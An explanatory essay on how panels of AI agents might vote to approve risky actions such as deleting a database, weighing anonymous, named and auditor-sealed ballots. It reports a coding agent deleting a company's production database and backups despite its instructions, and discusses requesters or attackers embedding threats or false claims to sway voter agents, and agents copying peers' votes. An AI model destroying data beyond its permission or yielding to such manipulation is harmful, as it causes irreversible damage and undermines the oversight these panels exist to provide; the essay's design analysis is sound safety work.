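# Anonymous voting by small groups of AI agents on sensitive actions

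## What the agents vote on and what anonymity means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, change files or pay out money as well as write text. Most of what agents do is harmless or easy to reverse. For the rest, some designers have a small group of other agents vote before the action goes ahead. Human committees often vote by secret ballot, and agents could in principle do the same, so that nobody can tell who cast which vote. It is far from obvious that this would work in a group of three to nine agents, on computers that record nearly everything they read and write, or that anyone should want it.

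A sensitive action is one that is hard to undo or could do serious harm, and it needs this kind of approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions on much the same two scales, reversibility and impact. Deleting a live database is hard to reverse and has a high impact. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of a small software company, PocketOS, and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, by the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the more recent data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9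 seconds*.

Suppose a hosting company uses an agent to clear out unused storage. This agent, the requester, asks to delete a customer database that it believes nobody needs any more. Five other agents each vote yes or no, and three yes votes approve the deletion. A ballot is an agent's recorded choice, with or without written reasons. The tally is the count, such as three to two, and the outcome is only whether the deletion may go ahead. The operator is the company, which runs the agents and answers for what they do.

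### Why five voters, and how the vote runs

The company could ask a person to approve the action, but people who get too many prompts click approve by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls "approval fatigue." In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe the same problem among staff who review dozens of harmless requests an hour, and they propose a voting system for changes to cloud infrastructure. A single AI reviewer would be quick and wouldn't tire, but a single mistake by that reviewer would decide the outcome.

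The usual argument for several reviewers is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently of one another, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more so as the group grows. Say each of the five agents would wrongly approve a harmful deletion one time in five. The chance that at least three of them do so together is

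$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058,$$

so the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%.

Independence carries the whole argument, and language models don't have much of it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

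$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ̄ came out at 0.391. Five judges were then worth just under two independent votes, nine were worth about 2.2, and no panel of this sort could get past about 2.6. The nine together answered 72.0% of the items correctly. The best of them alone managed 71.8%.

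He and Yu ran a test much closer to the database case. They generated 500 requests modelled on infrastructure work, including backup deletions, and counted how often each arrangement approved something unsafe. An agent reviewing its own request did so 18.5% of the time. A panel of copies of one model did no better, at 21.0%, while a panel that mixed models and professional roles did so 0.3% of the time. The roles may explain much of the apparent conflict with Kohli's result. Kohli gave every judge the same standard prompt, and when He and Yu replaced their specialised roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%.

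The 0.3% figure also makes plain voting look somewhat better than it is. The mixed panel used weighted votes and vetoes (without the vetoes the figure was 3.7%), the copies all ran a compact model, and the requests came from templates that the two researchers had labelled themselves. They did not include a simple three-out-of-five count in their comparison.

*Voting-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives two reasons for voting besides accuracy: fairness between agents with different perspectives, and accountability, since a voting record lets people trace which agent chose what. This kind of accountability requires votes that identify the agents who cast them.

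In He and Yu's system, a vote on the deletion would run roughly as follows. The requester writes a contract that names the database, the exact operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, for instance that a restorable backup exists. It attaches a record of what it read and which tools it ran. Control software scores the danger, picks the voters and sends each the same bundle. Every voter works in its own isolated container, with a read-only snapshot of the system and no outside network, so it can neither carry out the deletion nor confer with the others. It returns a cryptographically signed vote, confidence score and reason, and the software then destroys the container. An aggregator checks the signatures and applies the decision rule. Only the last component, a gate, can delete anything. It checks the whole package again before it executes or refuses the request.

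The rule in the five-agent example only counts yes votes. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a fuller rule, with one threshold for approval, another for rejection, vetoes for certain voters, and escalation when none of these decides the request. If both thresholds are three and no voter has a veto, the two rules give the same result whenever all five agents vote. If one agent crashes and the other four split two to two, the request escalates under the fuller rule, perhaps to a human.

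### What a system can hide, and from whom

In a vote like this, a designer might want to hide each ballot and the reasons given with it. The designer might also want to hide the tally, which reveals more than the outcome does, and the time at which each ballot arrived. If the software draws its five voters from a larger pool, the designer might want to hide who voted as well.

People tend to skip the question of whom to hide these things from. An observer is anyone who might learn a vote, and the example has five kinds:

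- a fellow voter;
- the requester, which wants its deletion approved;
- the host system, meaning the software and machines on which the agents run;
- an auditor with authority to examine the vote later;
- an outsider, such as the customer or an attacker.

Now let agent 2 vote no because it can find no backup, and let the deletion pass anyway, three to two. The system tells the other four agents that the request passed and nothing more. They cannot tell how agent 2 voted. Meanwhile the host system keeps a log, a stored record of what each agent received, produced and did, with times, and one line of it amounts to "agent 2, no, no restorable backup". The operator can open that file whenever it likes. In this set-up the observers can learn the following, besides the outcome:

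| Observer | Who voted | Ballots | Reasons | Tally | Arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow voter | Yes | Own only | Own only | No | Own only |
| Requester | No | No | No | No | No |
| Host system, and the operator through it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor with access to the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider | No | No | No | No | No |

A vote is anonymous if a stated observer cannot link it to the agent that cast it. An operator who advertises "anonymous voting" without stating the observer is not exactly lying, but the phrase then means very little.

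A named vote is recorded with the identity of the agent that cast it. The votes in He and Yu's system are named because each signed record includes the voter's registered ID and role, and the proof sent to the gate contains every record.

A sealed vote is hidden from fellow voters, but an authorised auditor can open it later. The clearest working example uses human voters. In *Privocracy*, Camponês, Pereira and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a group of administrators votes privately on privileged computer commands. The system is designed to reveal only whether a command was approved, keeping even the tally inside protected hardware. If a command turns out to have done damage, a majority of the voters, rather than a single official, can decide to open that vote and see who chose what.

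Research on language models often uses "anonymous voting" to mean hiding who proposed each answer rather than who cast each vote. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared "anonymous" with "public" voting, which differed in whether voters could see who had proposed each answer. The ballots were anonymous in both. The "blinded voting" in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) likewise puts random labels on the proposals. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) has separate settings for whether agents see the names on the answers and whether they see the votes already cast. In the database example, hiding the proposer would hide which agent asked for the deletion, but it would not help agent 2.

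### Neighbouring ideas

Anonymity hides who cast which vote, which is separate from keeping the outcome secret. If the deletion passes, the customer will notice that the database is gone, even if the system keeps every ballot anonymous. Five agents could also vote by name in front of one another and keep the decision secret from everyone else.

Anonymity alone does not protect a voter from pressure. If nobody can read agent 4's ballot but agent 4 keeps a signed copy, the requester, or whoever runs agent 4, can demand to see the copy and reward or punish agent 4 for its vote. Protection from pressure requires a stronger property: a voter must be unable to prove how it voted, even if it wants to. Someone who casts a paper ballot in a booth leaves with no evidence of the vote, whereas an agent with a complete transcript of its own work has a record it could show.

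Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, has a technical sense of "anonymous" that has nothing to do with hiding. There, a rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that swapping ballots between voters never changes the outcome:

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_5) = f(v_{\pi(1)},\dots,v_{\pi(5)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi.$$

A three-out-of-five rule passes this test even if the operator publishes every ballot with the voter's name on it. He and Yu's rule fails because it gives voters different weights and gives some roles a veto. Their system multiplies each yes voter's weight by its confidence and requires the sum to reach a threshold, so yes votes from agents with different weights are not interchangeable. CSIRO presents the same choice as a matter of fairness, in which designers can give each agent one vote, and so equal rights, or weight the votes by role.

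### Who the five voters are

The five agents in the example may be different models, as in Kohli's panel, or copies of one model with different instructions. The choice affects both how good the vote is and how well it could stay secret. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three automatically generated expert personas debate and vote, all on the same Llama 3 model. He and Yu combined the two approaches by giving different models roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Different models may be identifiable by their habits of wording. Copies share those habits, but a copy told to think about backups will probably write about them, which could also identify it.

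A third possibility is that the agents act for different people. One of the five might represent the hosting company, another the customer, another an insurer. Each vote then reflects a client's interest as well as the agent's judgement, and each client would like to know how its agent voted. The nearest evidence comes from blockchain organisations whose members vote on proposals, often with votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which Capponi and colleagues had agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight such organisations and found strong agreement with the real outcomes. Because those proposals had already been decided, the experiment shows little about agents that have real clients and something to lose.

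Hardly anyone has studied the exact setting of the example. In He and Yu's work, AI agents vote on dangerous actions, but every vote carries a name. In the work of Camponês and colleagues, people vote on dangerous commands by secret ballot. The agents in Kaesberg's thesis vote anonymously, but on exam questions and logic puzzles. No published experiment appears to test whether agents' votes on a sensitive action can stay anonymous in a small, logged group, or whether hiding them leads to better decisions. The large literature on electronic elections is only partly useful because, as Camponês and colleagues point out, it mostly assumes rare votes with many voters, whereas an approval group is small and votes often. The available evidence therefore comes from related work on cryptographic voting, methods for identifying which model produced a text, experiments with panels of language models,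 and the economics of human committees.

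## The case for anonymous votes

Defenders of anonymous voting argue that a vote is useful only if it reports the voter's own judgement. The company in the database example asks five agents because it wants five judgements. An agent that votes yes to gain a reward or avoid a later punishment adds nothing to the count. If one party sways all five agents, the company has in effect asked that party five times, and it loses the gain in accuracy that Condorcet's theorem describes. Nobody can reward or punish a vote without learning what it was, so defenders conclude that an agent whose vote is hidden has no reason to vote against its own judgement.

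Charles Dodgson, the voting theorist better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote in 1881 that bribery had been "rampant in the days of open elections" and hoped that the secret ballot had reduced it (quoted in Dal Bó, *Bribing Voters*, 2004). According to Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), vote buying usually fails for three reasons: it is a crime, the buyer may never pay, and a bribed voter can "drink your beer, and cast her ballot in secret however she likes." None of these protects votes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger on which programs can hold and pay out money.

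That is why much of the current design work comes from people who build voting systems for Ethereum. Activity on this large blockchain is still transparent by default, according to PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026). One of their designs, *Private Multisig v0.1*, resembles the database example. It is a plan for a shared wallet that pays out only when enough members of a small group approve. It promises members that their ballots will be secret and that "their choices are not influenced by how early participants vote." Some builders of model panels guard against a related influence by putting random labels on proposals, since an agent cannot favour a proposal for its author if it doesn't know the author.

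### How to buy five votes for almost nothing

Dal Bó's model shows how badly a committee can do when an outsider sees its votes. Suppose that each of the five voters loses 10 if a harmful deletion passes, and cares about nothing else except money. The outsider promises each voter 11 if its yes proves decisive, meaning that the request would have failed without it, and 0.01 for any other yes. A voter's payoff then depends on how many of the other four vote yes:

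| Yes votes among the other four | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the deletion fails either way) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 (this voter decides) | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 (the deletion passes either way) | 0.01 − 10 = −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes has the higher payoff in every row, so each voter votes yes whatever it expects the others to do. The deletion passes 5–0. Only three yes votes were needed, so no single vote was decisive, and the outsider owes each voter 0.01. It pays 0.05 in total for a decision that costs the voters 50.

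An agent deciding alone would have required a bribe of more than 10. Corrupting the panel that the company set up for safety therefore takes a bribe 1/200 as large.

Understanding the trick doesn't help the voters escape it. They may promise one another to vote no, but each does better by breaking the promise. Dal Bó shows that the trick works for committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. The voters must believe the briber will pay, since the briber would owe 33 if exactly three voted yes. Dal Bó assumes the briber has a reputation to protect. On a blockchain, a program could hold the 33 and pay it out automatically.

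### What hiding the votes changes

If the outsider learns only whether the deletion passed, it can no longer single out a decisive vote. It can still pay for the outcome. It promises three of the voters 10.01 each if the deletion goes through, and these three now gain slightly from approval, so a yes can never hurt them. The price has gone from 0.05 to just over 30, or in general to

$$\frac{N+1}{2}\,\theta,$$

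where *N* is the (odd) number of voters and θ the loss to each.

This is a large improvement, but secrecy protects only against offers that pay extra for a decisive vote. A briber who can see the votes but offers only a flat sum for each yes also has to pay about 30 to be sure of winning. And an outsider who gains 40 from the deletion will still buy it, even though the voters lose 50.

It may not defeat even that if the system publishes the tally. Let the outsider offer each voter a small sum *b* if the count is five to nothing. A unanimous tally reveals every ballot, so the outsider knows whom to pay. A voter who expects the other four to vote yes cannot stop the deletion and may as well collect *b*. If exactly two of the others vote yes, however, its own yes lets the deletion through, and it loses 10 with no bribe to show for it. Suppose it thinks that each of the others will vote yes with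 probability *p*, independently. Voting yes is then the better choice when

$$b\,p^4 > 10 \cdot 6p^2(1-p)^2.$$

With *b* at 0.01, *p* has to be nearly 99%. With *b* at 1, it has to be about 89%, and buying all the votes costs 5, still far below 30. The outsider's main task is to persuade each voter that the others have already been bought. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's jury-tampering case. Based on a witness's testimony, Hoffa seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest. Agents in isolated containers would have difficulty checking such a claim because they couldn't confer with each other.

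A payment that depends on a unanimous vote is a stronger incentive in a small group. If a thousand voters each vote yes 99% of the time, the vote is unanimous about once in 23,000 tries, so nobody would count on the payment. With five such voters, it is unanimous 95% of the time. Dal Bó also describes more complicated offers, with different payments for different vote shares, that can in theory secure a unanimous yes for almost nothing. These work only if every voter knows all the offers. A briber could inform a panel of five with one message, but would have to advertise in the mass media to inform voters in a general election.

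A defender of anonymity can reply that the system should also hide the tally, as the one Camponês and colleagues built for human administrators does. The voters must also believe that the tally is hidden. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that politicians can weaken voters' confidence in the secret ballot merely by offering to buy votes.

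A unanimity rule is another defence besides secrecy. It makes every voter decisive, and the outsider must pay 50 even if it sees every ballot. But any one agent can then block anything. If each agent wrongly refused a harmless request one time in ten, and they erred independently, a panel of five would block 41% of harmless requests if it required unanimity and about 1% if it required only three votes to approve.

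In Dal Bó's model, secrecy stops making the vote more expensive to buy once the penalty for approving a bad action is large enough. Suppose the people the voters answer to impose a penalty of *h* on a voter for approving a bad action. If votes are visible, they punish only those who voted yes, and the outsider pays 5*h* or 3(10 + *h*), whichever is less. If votes are hidden, they cannot tell who voted yes and punish every voter when a bad action passes, so the price is 3(10 + *h*). At *h* = 4, buying the vote costs 20 if votes are visible and 42 if they are hidden. From *h* = 15 upwards, the two prices are equal. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from accountability is "strong and well advised".

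### Retaliation and traded votes

When a panel votes regularly on whether to approve actions, a voter can be punished next month for a vote cast today. For example, suppose five companies share a computing cluster. Each has one agent on the panel, and all five agents, including the requester's, vote on every request.

Company A requests an action that would cost company B 10. A warns that if B's agent votes no, A's agent will oppose B's next request, which is worth 30 to B. If the agents of C, D and E are each as likely to approve that request as not, A's vote will decide it three times in eight. Voting no therefore costs B 11.25 on average, which is more than the 10 it could save, so B's agent votes yes even when its no vote would have stopped the action.

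With hidden votes and no published tally, a lone no vote against a request that passes is safe, because A gets its way and never learns of the vote. But if the request fails, A knows that at least three of the other four agents voted no, since its own voted yes. A can therefore threaten in advance to oppose all four companies if it loses. Whenever B's vote is decisive, B faces the same comparison as before, 11.25 against 10. Secrecy doesn't remove the threat, but it does make it clumsier, since A may punish a company that supported it and will make up to four enemies at once.

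Vote trading follows a similar pattern. Suppose A, B and C each want an action that is worth 25 to the company requesting it and costs each of the other four 10. If everyone votes on the merits, each request fails four to one. If A, B and C agree to support one another, all three requests pass. Each of them gains 5 overall, while D and E each lose 30.

The three partners' votes are exactly enough to pass a request, so if A's request fails, A knows that B or C broke its promise and can call off the deal. A partner that expects to gain enough from later rounds therefore does better by keeping its promise. A fourth partner would weaken this deterrent, because one broken promise would no longer change the outcome. In a large electorate with secret ballots, C could break its promise unnoticed.

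Scholars disagree about whether trading votes is bad. Dal Bó cites Coleman, and Buchanan and Tullock, who valued it because it lets voters express how strongly they feel, and Riker and Brams, who worried that it harms those outside the deal. If each action in the example were worth 45 instead of 25, the same trades would leave the five companies better off overall. Hiding the votes makes trades harder whether they help or hurt the group as a whole.

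### Buterin's proposal for personal voting agents

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the best-known proposal to combine AI voters with secret ballots. It concerns DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which are blockchain organisations whose token holders vote on proposals. "Without privacy, governance becomes a social game," Buterin wrote in a January 2026 post, which The Block covered in *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). He also complained in the post that people tire of voting every week.

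A plan followed in February, which Rodrigues (2026), in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, described. Each member would have a personal AI model, trained on the member's past messages and stated values, to vote on the thousands of decisions that a DAO faces. "We use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem," Buterin wrote. (An LLM is a large language model.)

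Agents that handle confidential material, such as job applications, would work inside sealed hardware or through multi-party computation, in which several machines compute jointly on data that none of them sees in full. For the ballots, Buterin wants zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets members prove they have the right to vote without revealing their vote or the wallet behind it. According to Rodrigues, the dangers this is meant to prevent include coercion, bribery and "whale watching", in which small voters copy the largest token holders. Copied votes damage a count as bought ones do, because they add no new judgement.

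The proposal supports anonymity for agents that represent different people, but it gives less support to letting agents decide on sensitive actions. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes these "personal governance agents" as voting on routine matters and handing high-impact or ambiguous decisions back to their users, so a human would presumably decide whether to delete a customer's database.

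Buterin's earlier design, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, or MACI, is meant to keep voters from proving how they voted. Voters can replace the key that signs their votes, so a briber who is shown a signed vote cannot tell whether a later message has overridden it. A participant in the discussion of the design found that whoever votes first can get around this by casting the vote, then replacing the key with one that nobody can use, and showing the briber both messages. In another February 2026 post, according to Cryptonews' *Vitalik Backs Anonymous Voting for Ethereum*, Buterin paired MACI with prediction markets, so that the markets provide accountability while voters stay anonymous.

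### Competing owners and a single operator

An AI agent has little use for a bribe of 0.01, so in practice the bribe would go to its owner, who can tell the agent how to vote. If the five agents act for different owners, Dal Bó's model fits them well, because each owner controls one vote and bears only its own share of the harm. The case for anonymity is strongest here, but anonymity is also hardest to achieve, because an owner who can read its agent's log can show that log to a briber. To prevent this, the system would have to hide each agent's vote from its owner, who wants to know it, or at least leave the owner with no convincing evidence to show.

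Most of the bribery argument doesn't apply when one operator owns all five agents. A small bribe works only because each voter ignores the harm to the other four. A single operator controls every vote and bears the whole loss, so an outsider would have to pay it more than that loss. The agents also have no separate interests, so they have no reason to trade votes. Retaliation works only if the voter still exists after the vote, and in He and Yu's system the software destroys each voter's container once the vote is over.

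The agents themselves can still be pressured. A requester, or an attacker who has taken it over, can write promises, threats or false claims into a request. If it then sees each ballot, it learns which wording influenced which agent and can tailor the next request. It would learn much less from the outcome alone. Agents may also follow votes they can see, though experiments on models would need to test this. Collecting all the ballots before revealing any prevents it, even if the votes are made public afterwards.

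Training could also pressure agents to conform. If the operator scores agents on how often they agree with the majority, each vote carries a small reward for conformity, much like the 0.01 in the bribe. Hiding individual votes from the scoring process would remove that reward, but it would also stop the operator from finding and correcting an agent that votes badly. It would be easier for the operator to score something other than agreement.

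## The case for votes with names attached

The main argument for named votes is practical, since an operator who cannot see individual votes cannot tell which agent votes badly. Long before AI agents existed, philosophers also objected to secret voting on moral grounds, arguing that anyone who decides for other people owes them an account of the decision.

### A vote as a trust

The English jurist Jeremy Bentham applied this idea to parliaments. He called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and concluded that a regular government should not rely on it. The quotation site WIST traces the line to a text on publicity, which is a chapter of *An Essay on Political Tactics*. Liberty Fund's *Works of Jeremy Bentham* dates the essay to 1791. It deals with procedure in political assemblies, above all the British Parliament and the new National Assembly of France. Bentham later campaigned for a secret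 ballot for the citizens who elect an assembly.

John Stuart Mill wanted ordinary citizens to vote openly too. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argues that a vote gives its holder power over other people. Nobody can have a moral right to such power, so the voter holds it as a trust and must use it for the public good, as a juror must. The public is therefore entitled to know how the voter used it. Mill adds that if the vote belonged to the voter, nobody could blame the voter for selling it.

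Mill allowed exceptions to open voting. Members of a private club may vote secretly on whether to admit someone, because they owe nothing to anyone else. Secrecy may also be "the smaller evil" where a landlord or employer can dictate votes, since an open voter would then answer to that person instead of the public. Mill thought such coercion was declining in England and selfish voting was the growing danger.

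Critics of Mill object that this holds citizens to a standard meant for legislators. Citizens vote partly in self-defence, nobody appointed them to the task, and one vote among millions carries hardly any power. By contrast, voters choose a member of parliament to act for them and can dismiss the member at the next election, but they can't do so sensibly without knowing how the member voted.

An agent on the five-member panel is even more of a delegate. The operator appoints it, gives it its purpose and can replace it at any time, and its vote does not exist to protect the agent's own interests. The agent also has a large share of the power. If each of the other four members is as likely to vote yes as no, the agent's vote decides the outcome three times in eight.

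Mill's argument also implies that the people an agent acts for have a claim to see its vote. That includes the operator and arguably the customer whose database is at stake, but not fellow voters. When five companies share a panel, though, every vote has power over all five, so by Mill's reasoning each company could see all the votes.

### Voting in a way one can defend

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived Mill's position in their 1990 paper *Unveiling the Vote*, which distinguishes two ideals of voting. Under the preference ideal, people vote for whatever they want most, including their private interests, while under the judgement ideal they vote for what they think is best for everyone. A company that asks five agents about a deletion clearly wants them to follow the judgement ideal.

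Their case for open voting starts from how little one vote matters in a large electorate. A voter who would be $12,000 better off if one candidate won, and who has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, gains an expected one dollar by voting for that candidate. Almost any other motive can outweigh that dollar, including whim, prejudice or the wish to be on the winning side. If friends and colleagues may learn of the vote, the voter has to be able to defend it to them, and the easiest vote to defend in a varied society is one based on the common good.

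Much of this doesn't apply to a panel of five. Each vote has a three-in-eight chance of deciding the outcome, so the same $12,000 makes a vote worth $4,500. That gives an owner who votes through an agent a strong selfish motive, which embarrassment may not overcome. Brennan and Pettit limit their argument to large electorates and concede that bribery might be a problem in small ones. They also don't want individual votes recorded, and suggest something like a separate booth for each candidate, so that whoever happens to be in the polling station can see how people vote.

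Brennan and Pettit's mechanism also depends on a desire for social acceptance, which we shouldn't assume AI agents have. And a language model can write a fluent, public-spirited defence of almost any vote. They answer the same worry about people by pointing out that friends usually see through hypocrisy, but an operator who skims five well-written paragraphs may not.

Mill describes a mechanism that relies less on shame. People who must account for their actions have to work out beforehand what they will say, which forces them to deliberate. An operator can get some of that benefit by requiring written reasons, even if nobody knows which agent wrote which reason.

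Manin raises a different problem with open voting. If anyone can look up anyone's vote, people will check how those they know voted, so voters end up answering to family, neighbours and colleagues instead of the public. This matters less for agents because the operator can decide in advance who can see the record.

### What a 4–1 tally leaves out

With people, publicity is supposed to work before the vote. With agents, names are more useful afterwards.

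Suppose the panel approves the deletion four to one, and the database turns out to be in daily use. The operator can tell from the tally alone that four agents were wrong, but not which four. If it replaces an agent at random, it has a 20% chance of removing the only one that was right. If the votes have names attached, the operator can see that agent 2 dissented and look at what it did differently. Perhaps agent 2 searched for a backup while the others took the requester's word that one existed. Unsigned reasons might also reveal that one agent searched, but they wouldn't show whether agent 2 usually checks.

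One vote is weak evidence about an agent, so the bigger loss from anonymity is the record of each agent's votes over time. Suppose four of the agents each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests, and agent 5 approves half of them. If they err independently, the panel approves 2.8% of harmful requests. Replacing agent 5 with an agent as good as the others would lower this to 0.9%. Over 40 harmful requests, a named record would show about 20 wrong votes by agent 5 and about four by each of the others. An operator with only the tallies would count about 36 wrong votes out of 200, the same average as for five agents that each err 18% of the time. The operator might suspect from the spread of the tallies that the agents differ, but could not tell which one to replace.

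Names also allow the operator to weight votes by past accuracy. In the simplest case, harmful and harmless requests are equally common, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the agents err independently. The most accurate rule then gives an agent that is right with probability $p_i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better agent outvotes three of the weaker ones. An agent no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero. These weights assume that agents err independently, which language models do not, so two near-identical agents would be counted twice. The operator also needs linked votes to discover which agents share mistakes. Kohli had to know which model gave which answer to measure how far nine models shared their mistakes.

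However, the record would capture bad approvals better than bad refusals. The operator learns of a bad approval when something breaks, but it rarely learns of a bad refusal, because nobody carries out the refused action. An agent that refused everything would therefore look perfect. Bad approvals may also be too rare to be useful for comparing agents.

There are other ways to find a weak voter. The operator can test its agents on invented requests with known answers, as He and Yu did with their 500, which requires no live ballots. It can also keep the bundle that the voters received and run each agent on it another hundred times. Since language models don't always repeat an answer, the reruns would show how likely each agent was to approve the deletion, but not how it actually voted. That is often enough for a company that owns all five agents. Companies that bring their own agents to a shared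 panel cannot rerun one another's, so they would find it much harder to identify a weak voter without names.

### What the name refers to

A record of this kind works only if each name refers to the same voter over time. "Agent 4" could refer to a container that existed for one minute, a model with a particular set of instructions, or a role such as security auditor. The signature on a vote in He and Yu's system proves that the holder of a certain key cast it, but not which model produced it. If a developer updates the model but keeps the ID, the record combines the votes of two different voters. But if every edit to the instructions creates a new ID, no agent will have a long enough record to judge.

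Chan and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Every instance of a system, down to a single chat session, could have an ID with information attached, so that an investigator would know whom to contact after an incident. On a voting panel, the ID would need to link the instance to its model version, its instructions and the organisation responsible for it.

Even a good ID has limits. If all five voters are copies of one model, a flaw in the model counts against all of them, whichever agent voted the wrong way. On a panel open to outside owners, someone whose agent had a bad record could register it again under a new ID.

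### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives defenders of named votes a legal argument, though it is weaker than it first appears. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system presents a risk and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system, and also requires it to monitor the system's operation. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. A company that builds a panel for its own use would probably be both provider and deployer.

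None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For the product systems, the Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law protects people equally well.

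The European Commission applies the Act's rules for AI systems to agents, but the logging duties cover only high-risk systems. A panel that votes on deletions at an ordinary hosting company probably isn't high-risk. It might be if the company ran critical digital infrastructure and the panel qualified as a "safety component", a part meant to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property. The same five agents would much more clearly count as high-risk if they voted on which job applicants to reject.

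It is also unclear whether a vote inside the panel is an event that the system must record. Commentators read the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as treating agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. If the panel is one system, its operator could argue that a log of requests and outcomes is enough. The aai-institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

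That argument is weakest when a single voter starts to go wrong. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A log without names would make it harder to trace drift in agent 5, so recording who cast each vote would better serve the purpose of Article 12. The article's wording does not require this, since the only people it expressly requires a log to identify are those who verify matches in remote biometric identification.

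Even on the strictest reading, the three articles require a record that the operator and the authorities can examine, but they don't require the agents to see one another's votes. The panel also cannot replace human oversight, which Article 26 assigns to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

### Whether an agent needs protection

Secret ballots protect people who have something to lose. Mill listed landlords, employers and customers among those who coerced voters, and figure skating for years hid which judge had given which mark. Because an AI agent has no home or career to lose, defenders of named votes can argue that Mill's exception for coerced voters never applies to it, and that only the duty to account for its vote remains.

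But a vote can go wrong even when no voter is afraid. Mill wrote that English voters now needed their minds "emancipated" far more than their circumstances. A language model trained to be agreeable may copy another agent's vote just because that agent has an impressive title. In the jury-theorem example, independent voting cut the error rate from 20% for one agent to about 6% for five. If agent 1 votes first and each of the others copies it half the time, the group's error rate rises to about 17%, only slightly better than a single agent's.

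Brennan and Pettit thought social pressure did little harm in a pluralistic society, where it comes from many directions. They made an exception for closed, homogeneous communities, and five copies of one model are nearly as homogeneous as a group can be.

Revealing the named votes only after everyone has voted would stop this copying. But it would not help if agents vote differently because they expect their names to appear, or if they remember past votes and learn whom to follow.

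The people behind an agent can lose a great deal. If company B's agent votes against company A, A can retaliate against B. Pressure can also arise within a single company. Suppose an engineer maintains agent 4, which has voted against three product launches. A sales director who can read the log will know which agent to complain about, and the engineer may loosen its instructions to avoid conflict. In the company's records, this would look the same as correcting a faulty agent. Mill accepted secrecy in such situations, where the voter answers in practice to "some powerful individual". A company that records names therefore has to restrict who can read them, for instance to an auditor who opens the votes only after something has gone wrong.

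## The case for votes hidden from peers but open to an auditor

The arguments for anonymous votes and for named votes are largely about different observers. Bribery requires an outsider to see the ballot, retaliation requires company A to see it, and copying requires a fellow voter to see it. But a single reader with the whole record can discover that agent 5 approves half of all harmful requests. Supporters of sealed votes would therefore hide each ballot from fellow voters, the requester and outsiders, and let one accountable auditor open it.

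He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, apply the same idea to the owners of agents. They describe a Chinese national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties an agent to a verified person or company without revealing the owner's identity to the businesses the agent deals with. Most of the team work for bodies that take part in the system, but they are frank about its limits.

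### Removing, delaying and splitting names

The simplest design needs no new cryptography. The host system records who voted, strips the names and passes on only the outcome. But anyone who can read the log can see how each agent voted without being detected, and a dishonest administrator could replace agent 2's name with agent 3's. If each agent signs its vote, the administrator can't make that swap. Unauthorised reading is harder to prevent. The company can encrypt the names so that only the auditor can decrypt them, but the host still runs the agents and may have had access to their votes as they were cast.

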